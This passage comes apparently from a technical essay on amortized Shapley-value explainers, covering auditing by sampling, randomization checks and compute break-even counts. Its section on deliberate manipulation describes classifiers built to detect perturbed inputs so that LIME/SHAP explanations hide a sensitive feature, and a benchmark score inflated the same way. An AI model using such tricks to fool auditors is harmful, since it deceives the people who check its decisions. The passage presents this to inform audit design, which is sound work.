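Suppose a fraud explainer encoded "fraud" by assigning the entire score to the address, with values of 0, 0 and 0.6. The total would be correct, but the values would be far off for two subsets, because the address alone should add nothing and the card and hour together should add 0.6. The squared errors over all six subsets sum to 1.16, compared with 0.04 for the exact Shapley values, so training would push the explainer away from this encoding. Regression onto sampled estimates also protects against it, because the labels come from the explained model.

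Exact Shapley values also give credit to the blood test in the hospital example. When the blood test is abnormal, the heart scan is 1, and the X-ray is 0, the Shapley values for the probability of outcome 1 are 0.3 for the heart scan, −0.1 for the X-ray and 0.2 for the blood test. A selector that shows only the heart scan would hide the blood test's contribution.

The protection depends on the random subsets. Jethani and colleagues warn in the EVAL-X paper that a network trained to output a separate linear model for each input could also encode the label. If training checked such a model only on the complete input, the values 0, 0 and 0.6 would look perfect. Label encoding is therefore good evidence that a useless explanation can score well, but weak evidence against explainers trained on a fixed value function. Those explainers' errors come from imperfect training, and a sampler can measure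 them.

A related problem does carry over, and it affects even exact Shapley values. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show that explanations for one class can make that class look more likely than it is. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the discharge note says the patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies" because the word lowers the probability, the remaining words might suggest a probability of 80%. Showing negative values alongside positive ones would reduce the problem.

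They also propose FastSHAP-KL, which gives a feature credit for bringing the probabilities of all classes closer to the full prediction. They scored explanations by how well the top-ranked features predicted the true label. On this measure, FastSHAP-KL did much better than FastSHAP on retinal photographs (an average log-likelihood of −1.400 against −1.851) and slightly worse on discharge notes (−0.634 against −0.627).

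### Auditing a network nobody understands

Anyone who can run the explained model can check a predicted Shapley value by sampling, without understanding the explainer's weights. This is the main reply to the objection that the explainer is itself opaque. The check is possible because the explained model, the input and the value function fully determine the Shapley value. This gives Shapley explainers an advantage over explanations that have no agreed correct answer.

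The auditor has to be able to run the model on partly hidden inputs, not just see its ordinary predictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, analyze an auditor who receives only a random set of inputs with their predictions and explanations. In their setting, an explanation is a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the input. The auditor can test the rule only if several of the inputs fall inside that region. With many features, the regions often contain so little of the data that an audit would need an impractically large number of inputs. They conclude that groups of users can't audit such explanations by pooling what they have received, and that an outside auditor would need more access to the model.

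Their proof doesn't cover Shapley values, which don't come with a region or a rule, but a similar difficulty arises. An auditor who has only complete payments and their explanations can check that the values add up, but they would still add up if two of them were swapped. To check the individual values, the auditor needs the model's output on subsets of the features. If there are three yes-or-no features and the baseline is "no" for each, other customers' payments might supply all eight combinations, but they couldn't supply every combination of sixty features.

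The auditor also needs a random sample of real queries. If 300 randomly chosen explanations are all accurate enough, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of explanations are bad, because a higher rate would put at least one bad explanation in the sample more than 95% of the time. The sample should come from a log of explanations that users have already received. Otherwise, the provider could run a sampler for a long time on the audited cases and use the explainer for everyone else.

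Finally, both sides must agree on the value function and on how large an error counts as bad. In the earlier example where new cards and new addresses always occurred together, the marginal values ranked the card first and the conditional values ranked the hour first. A provider who could choose the value function afterwards could defend either set as exact. Rudin illustrates the danger with a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race, an explanation might attribute a prediction to someone being black, although the model never uses race. An exact conditional Shapley value could lead readers to the same conclusion. In their checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report such ambiguity as a known failure mode.

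A lender that passes an audit with an error rate just under 1% could still have sent nearly 100 bad explanations out of 10,000, and the audit doesn't identify which ones. Automated warning signals can flag only some of them. Someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know why therefore needs a sampled estimate for their own application, with a margin of error. Applicants usually can't run the lender's model, so the lender or a regulator would have to provide this estimate. It would also have to be available on request, because applicants have little reason to doubt a wrong explanation. In the fraud study, some explanations raised participants' confidence without reliably making them more accurate.

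### Randomizing the explained model

Another test is whether explanations depend on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes replacing a model's trained weights with random ones, throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and comparing the explanations before and after. If the explanations barely change, they can't reveal much about what the model learned.

An amortized explainer would automatically fail this test without retraining, because it doesn't follow changes in the explained model. For a more useful test, researchers could train a second explainer on the randomized model, then compare how similar the two explainers' outputs are with how similar the two models' reference values are. If the outputs were much more alike than the reference values, the explainers would have learned a pattern that doesn't come from the model.

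The reference values matter because a low correlation isn't always a good sign. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) compared explanations from before and after randomizing a network's last layer. The rank correlation was 0.11 for SHAP, 0.30 for gradients and 0.49 for leave-one-out, which suggests that SHAP explanations depend on the model's weights. But *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that random noise in an explanation also lowers the correlation. Randomizing only the upper layers also leaves some of the network's activity nearly unchanged, so an accurate explanation may still resemble the old one somewhat. A smooth amortized explainer could therefore look worse on this test than a noisy KernelSHAP run for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

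Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report at least one randomization check, on either the model or the data. Nobody seems to have published one for an amortized Shapley explainer.

### Deliberate manipulation

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but a provider may also want misleading explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give the example of a company that screens job applications and wants its decisions to look fair. Such a company could train an explainer on altered labels that move credit from a protected characteristic to other features. If the total stayed the same, the explanations would still pass an efficiency check. A random audit of 300 cases would catch the alteration if it affected many applicants, but could easily miss it if it affected only a small group. The auditor would have to sample that group separately.

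Manipulation of the explained model is harder to detect. Hsia and colleagues describe earlier work by Slack and colleagues, who designed a classifier to rely on a sensitive feature without this showing in LIME or SHAP explanations. The trick works because both methods run the model on partly altered inputs, which the classifier can distinguish from real ones and respond to differently.

Hsia and colleagues used the same weakness to inflate a benchmark score, which measured how much a sentiment model's confidence fell when they removed the words that an explanation had highlighted. They trained a network to recognize film reviews with words removed and changed the sentiment model's output only on those, so its predictions on complete reviews stayed the same. The score rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one explanation method and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly highlighted words. The best score without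 this change was 0.38.

This kind of manipulation can also defeat a spot check. If KernelSHAP fills hidden features with a baseline or values from other rows, it runs the model on the same unnatural inputs that the explainer learned from. The explainer and the reference values would agree, but both would describe behavior that no real applicant encounters. An auditor could avoid this by training a new surrogate, which learns only from the model's outputs on complete inputs, where the model has to behave as it does in use. The resulting conditional values would include the surrogate's errors and could spread the sensitive feature's credit over correlated features.

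### Doing without a separate explainer

Sampling on demand avoids the need for a second network, but it is too slow for systems that must respond within milliseconds. TreeSHAP is fast and exact, but it works only for tree models and certain value functions.

A third option is a model that outputs its own Shapley values, such as ViaSHAP by Alkhatib and colleagues. Its training combines the usual prediction loss with a version of the FastSHAP loss that uses the model's own outputs on partly hidden inputs as the value function. By default, hidden features get a baseline value.

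Four versions of ViaSHAP were compared with XGBoost, random forests and a neural network designed for tabular data on 25 datasets. The version with the best average rank used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns its activation functions. Its lead over XGBoost and random forests was not statistically significant, and none of the models had been tuned, so the result shows rough parity. The versions built from ordinary neural networks did worse than all the competitors. Learning Shapley values did not seem to harm prediction, since the best version significantly outperformed an identical network trained without the Shapley loss. The best version's Shapley values were also significantly more accurate than those of a FastSHAP explainer trained to explain it.

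ViaSHAP can't explain a model that is already in use, so an organization would have to replace that model. Its values are still approximations. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that they are exact when training reaches the global minimum of the loss, the same kind of guarantee as FastSHAP's. The values always add up to the prediction because the prediction is defined as their sum, so checking the total can't detect errors. ViaSHAP therefore needs the same spot checks as a separate explainer. Users have one network to troubleshoot instead of two, but that network is no easier to understand.

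HarsanyiNet (2023) also computes Shapley values in a single pass, but Alkhatib and colleagues note that it requires a specific network design.

Rudin would replace the opaque model with a simple one. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes are just as accurate. Rudin finds that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. If a simple model just adds up a separate term for each feature, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its term minus that term's average, so no explainer is needed.

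These alternatives are most competitive on tables. Images and long texts leave fewer options, and checking an explainer there takes much more computation.

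## When the training cost is repaid

Training an explainer saves computation only if people request enough explanations from it. The break-even count is

N = T / (s − a)

where T is the cost of training the explainer, s is the cost of one sampled estimate, and a is the cost of one pass through the explainer. If training costs as much as a million runs of the explained model, and each explanation then takes one run instead of 1,001, the explainer has paid for itself after 1,000 explanations. Model runs are a sensible unit of cost for large models because, as Mayer and Wüthrich note, evaluating the value function is by far the most expensive step in sampling.

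The break-even count is of little use unless both methods are equally accurate, so s should be the compute that sampling needs to match the explainer's accuracy. A sampler's error falls with the square root of the number of samples. If the explainer's error is twice as large as its owner believes, a quarter of the samples would match it, and the true break-even count is about four times as high. If someone needs more accurate values than the explainer can produce, training it won't save compute, however many explanations they need.

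### FastSHAP's timings

Jethani and colleagues timed their image experiments on a single GPU. All figures are in minutes:

| | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training FastSHAP | 146.49 | 693.57 |
| Training the surrogate for KernelSHAP | 73.22 | 362.03 |
| Explaining 1,000 images: FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Explaining 1,000 images: KernelSHAP, zeros | 1,089.50 | 453.69 |
| Explaining 1,000 images: KernelSHAP, surrogate | 586.12 | 460.10 |

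On Imagenette, KernelSHAP with zeros takes 1.0895 minutes per image and FastSHAP takes 0.00004, so FastSHAP's 146.49 minutes of training break even after about 134 images (146.49/1.08946). On CIFAR-10, the break-even count is about 1,530 images. Part of the difference is that CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and Imagenette has 9,469, and training took 4.7 times as long on CIFAR-10.

The rest comes from KernelSHAP, which took 2.4 times as long per image on Imagenette as on CIFAR-10. The two times should be nearly equal, because both experiments used the same network design and image size, 196 patches, and the software's default number of subsets. At the CIFAR-10 speed, the Imagenette count would be 323 instead of 134.

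It is also unclear whether FastSHAP's training time includes training the surrogate. Jethani and colleagues say only that the training times cover "the surrogate and/or explainer models". FastSHAP's figure probably includes both, because the method needs both and its training time is about twice the surrogate's on each dataset.

The choice of KernelSHAP version matters too. KernelSHAP with zeros needs no surrogate. If KernelSHAP uses the same surrogate as FastSHAP, both methods have to pay for it, so only the explainer's own training counts towards T. The break-even counts in the four cases are:

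| | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with zeros, FastSHAP's time includes the surrogate | 134 | 1,529 |
| KernelSHAP with zeros, surrogate is extra | 202 | 2,327 |
| KernelSHAP with the surrogate, FastSHAP's time includes it | 125 | 721 |
| KernelSHAP with the surrogate, surrogate is extra | 250 | 1,508 |

The comparisons with the surrogate are fairer because both methods estimate the same Shapley values. But none of the four comparisons is at equal accuracy. Jethani and colleagues had no reference values for images, and each method did better on one of the two tests, inclusion and exclusion. If FastSHAP is only as accurate as KernelSHAP with a quarter of the default subsets, the break-even count rises from 134 to 538. If it is as accurate as KernelSHAP with ten times the default, the count falls to 13.

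### Counting model runs

*Stochastic Amortization* allows a better calculation because Covert and colleagues measured accuracy, and they measured computation in arithmetic operations instead of minutes. One run of their image classifier takes 17.6 billion operations. One run of the explainer takes 21.3 billion, or about 1.2 classifier runs, because the explainer has an extra transformer block.

Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. One epoch (one pass through the training images) therefore takes 3 × 21.3 billion operations per image, plus a few more to update the weights. This equals about 3.65 classifier runs per image, or about 183 over 50 epochs. Labeling each image takes at least 512 runs, so labeling accounts for most of the computation.

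That is why the labels in the equal-compute test used 183 fewer runs than KernelSHAP's default of 2,440. The explainers were more accurate with as few as 250 images, which suggests a break-even count of 250 or fewer when the explainer is trained on the same images it explains.

This count leaves out the validation labels, which Covert and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. They labeled 1,962 validation images to the same quality as the training images. If they used all of them in the smallest test, those labels took 4.4 million runs, about seven times the 610,000 allowed for the 250 training images. With the combined total, KernelSHAP could have used about 20,000 samples per image instead of 2,440. Covert and colleagues write that amortization still has a significant benefit after counting validation. This is plausible for the full dataset, where validation adds about a fifth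 to the number of runs used for labeling. For 250 images, a significant benefit would probably require a much smaller validation set.

The full dataset gives a count at equal accuracy. An explainer trained on labels from 512 runs was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000, so each explanation saves almost 20,000 runs. The table adds up the costs, with four extra training runs as an example of tuning:

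| Cost | Million model runs | Break-even count with all costs so far |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for 9,469 training images | 4.85 | 242 |
| Labels for 1,962 validation images | 1.00 | 293 |
| Training for 50 epochs | 1.73 | 379 |
| Four more training runs to tune the learning rate | 6.91 | 725 |
| Reference values for 100 images | 100 | 5,725 |

The 379 in the third row would be about 3,100 if the comparison were with KernelSHAP at its default of 2,440 runs. That figure would be misleading, because KernelSHAP at its default is much less accurate than the explainer.

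### Audits

The reference values account for most of the runs in the table. At a million samples per image, they took about 20 times as many runs as labeling the entire training set. Covert and colleagues wanted an accurate benchmark for research, but a company checking its own explainer could use fewer runs.

An auditor can estimate an explainer's average squared error without accurate reference values. For each image, the auditor draws two independent, unbiased sampled estimates and subtracts each from the explainer's output. Multiplying the two differences feature by feature and adding up the products gives, on average, the explainer's squared error, because the independent noise cancels out. In the three-feature fraud game, suppose the explainer outputs 0.3, 0.3 and 0. An estimate from one random order matches this output half the time and differs by 0.2 on two features the other half.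 With two independent orders, both estimates differ from the output a quarter of the time, and the products then sum to 0.08. Otherwise they sum to 0, so the average is 0.02, the explainer's true squared error.

If this audit used two permutation-sampling estimates for each of 100 images, with 20,000 runs per estimate, it would take 4 million runs instead of 100 million. The break-even count, including tuning, would then be about 925.

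Judging individual explanations takes more runs, because the noise no longer averages out. A reference estimate with 200,000 runs has about a tenth of this explainer's squared error. With that many runs per estimate, the random audit of 300 explanations from the previous section would take 60 million runs, which is what the explainer saves over about 3,000 explanations. A rare group that needs its own sample would require additional runs.

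### Model updates

Updating the explained model restarts the count. The old labels apply only to the old model, so training the new explainer requires new ones, and producing labels takes 77% of the 7.58 million runs in the first three rows of the table. Starting from the old explainer's weights could shorten the training but would not reduce the runs needed for labels. The company may be able to keep its old learning rate, but it has to repeat the audit.

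With the 4-million-run audit and no new tuning, each version of the image classifier would need about 580 requests for explanations. A company that updates its model once a month can reach that number with 20 requests a day. If it retrained the model daily, as Napolitano and Cagliero did in their network-security simulation, it would need 580 a day. *OperatorSHAP* concedes that few people outside industry will need so many explanations without changing the model in between.

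### Repairing explanations by sampling

The sampling fallback reduces the saving on each explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues count one run for an ordinary explanation and n + 1 for a repaired one, where n is the length of the short sampling run. If a share r of inputs gets repaired, the average cost is

1 + r × n

For a table with 60 features, 12 random orders take 721 runs, so repairing a fifth of the inputs takes about 145 runs per explanation on average. With a limit of 100 runs per explanation on average, a company could repair at most 14% of the inputs.

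The repairs can use up most of the saving on tabular data, where the best sampler in the FastSHAP comparison needed 200 to 500 runs to match the explainer. They multiply the break-even count by about 1.4 if the sampler needs 500 runs, and by 3.6 if it needs 200. These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because the repairs also make the explanations more accurate, and plain sampling would need more runs to match them.

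On longer texts, the combination can still save many model runs. On the toxic-language dataset, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that selective repair, averaging 1,000 runs per text, gave a lower squared error than permutation sampling with about 6,000. They labeled 2,000 training texts with 12 orders each, and fitting the mixing weights took up to two more estimates for each of 1,000 calibration texts. If 50 orders take 6,000 runs, 12 take about 1,440, so the labels and estimates took at most 5.8 million runs in total. At a saving of 5,000 runs per text, the method breaks even after about 1,150 texts. This count applies only to squared error. The mixture ranked words about as well as its short sampling run did, so someone who only needs the ranking might never save as many runs as training used.

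*Learn to Rank* (2026) shows the same effect, though its explainer ranks image regions and doesn't estimate Shapley values. Training took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs, and the break-even count was 1,190 images against the slowest competing method and 19,190 against the fastest. With three refinement steps per explanation, the counts rose to 1,240 and 51,760. Refinement adds about half a second per image, which is little compared with the slowest method's 14 seconds but removes most of the time saved over the fastest method, which takes 0.8 seconds. Shortening the training to two hours more than halved the counts, with a small loss of quality. The counts compare only running times, so they don't hold accuracy equal either.

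### Cheap models and exact methods

Small tabular models have much higher break-even counts than image classifiers, because samplers need fewer runs to match the explainer's accuracy. Suppose a shop trains FastSHAP on 40,000 payments for 50 epochs and draws 32 subsets per payment in each epoch. Training then takes 64 million runs of the value function. If permutation sampling with reversed orders needs 200 to 500 runs per payment to match the explainer, the break-even count is between 128,000 and 320,000 payments. A large payment processor might explain that many payments in an hour, but a small shop might not reach that count before the next model update.

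A small model runs quickly, so neither option necessarily takes long. With 12 features, as in the census data, exact values need 4,096 runs per person, so the 64 million runs would be enough to compute exact explanations for about 15,600 people. In the fraud game, exact values take eight runs, so an explainer could save at most seven.

The case against training an explainer is even clearer for tree models, because TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values without sampling. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists exact algorithms for linear models, graph neural networks and Gaussian processes as well. Each algorithm works only with particular value functions. For example, TreeSHAP can't compute conditional values from a surrogate neural network, even if the original model is a set of trees.

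### Faster samplers

Samplers developed since the main comparisons with explainers have reduced s. If a sampler reaches the same accuracy with a third of the runs, the break-even count triples.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit boosted trees to the model's outputs on a sample of subsets. They compute the trees' Shapley values exactly, use sampling to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions, and add the two together. This works because the Shapley values of a sum of two games equal the sum of their Shapley values. If the trees imitate the model well, the difference is small and sampling adds little noise. The method's error was up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling's.

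Fumagalli and colleagues use a different property. Shapley values stay the same if each subset's value is replaced with half the difference between it and the value of all the features outside the subset. In the fraud game, the empty set gets −0.3, half of 0 − 0.6, and the card alone gets 0.1, half of 0.3 − 0.1, so adding the card raises the value by 0.4. Because the bonus for a new card at night cancels out, adding the card to any subset without it gives the same increase, which is the card's Shapley value.

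This explains why samplers do better when they pair each subset with its complement. Pairing removes interactions among even numbers of features, which don't affect the Shapley values, and leaves those among odd numbers. The new sampler, OddSHAP, uses boosted trees to find the most important remaining interactions and includes them in a KernelSHAP-style regression. With 10,000 runs, its squared error was 6 to 62 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on seven benchmarks. *PolySHAP* (2026) also adds interaction terms to the regression and reports more accurate estimates than KernelSHAP and permutation sampling.

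OddSHAP's largest gains over Leverage SHAP may matter least for this comparison, because they came on tree models, which boosted trees approximate easily and TreeSHAP already explains exactly. Six of the eight OddSHAP benchmarks use tree models. With about 100 runs per feature, OddSHAP's squared error on these was between 4 and more than 600 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. On the two neural networks, it was only 1.7 times lower for a language model and 2.7 times lower for a vision transformer.

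If a sampler cut the 20,000 runs in the ImageNette example by a factor of 2.7, the break-even count before tuning and audits would rise from 379 to about 1,020. A factor of 6.5 would raise it to about 2,460, assuming Witter and colleagues measured that gain in squared error, as they did in their plots. These projections are rough because the vision benchmark divided each image into 16 patches instead of 196, and nobody seems to have compared the new samplers directly with an amortized explainer.

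Explainers could also train on estimates from the new samplers, but they would probably gain less. Each label uses few model runs, and 512 runs for 196 patches is fewer than three per patch. Witter and colleagues found that their tree-based version does worse than KernelSHAP when samples are that scarce. OddSHAP needs at least ten runs per feature to use its regression, and below that it returns the Shapley values of the fitted trees. These values are biased, so they are risky training labels. Witter and colleagues have an unbiased version that fits the trees on one part of the sample and corrects them on another. It would be a safer source of labels if each label could use more runs.

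The new samplers also require computation beyond running the model. Fumagalli and colleagues estimate that OddSHAP's regression takes on the order of 40 billion operations for 20,000 model runs, about as much as two runs of the image classifier. For a small tabular network, the regression would take far more computation than the 20,000 runs. The researchers recommend limiting the number of interactions when the sample is large.

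### Response time

A company may want an explainer even if it never reaches the break-even count, because it produces each explanation faster. FastSHAP explained an image in about 2.4 milliseconds, while KernelSHAP took between 27 and 65 seconds. Splitting the sampling across 100 GPUs would cut 27 seconds to about 0.3 seconds, which is still too slow for a live risk system, and would not reduce the total computation.

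Suppose a support desk needs only 100 explanations before the next model update, but a customer is waiting for each one. With the ImageNette figures, sampling would take 2 million classifier runs and the explainer 7.58 million before tuning and audits. Covert and colleagues needed about four hours on one GPU for 50 epochs, or roughly 120 classifier runs per second. At that speed, the explainer takes 13 more GPU hours than sampling but saves each customer a wait of almost three minutes, a trade-off many companies would accept.

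For explanations that nobody needs immediately, such as those in a monthly report or a reply to a written complaint, total computation is the better basis for choosing a method. A company that knows the inputs in advance can also compute sampled estimates overnight and store them. If only some explanations are urgent, it can show the explainer's output at once and replace it when a sampled estimate is ready. This saves no computation, because the company runs both methods, but a wrong explanation stays on the screen for minutes instead of going into the customer's file.
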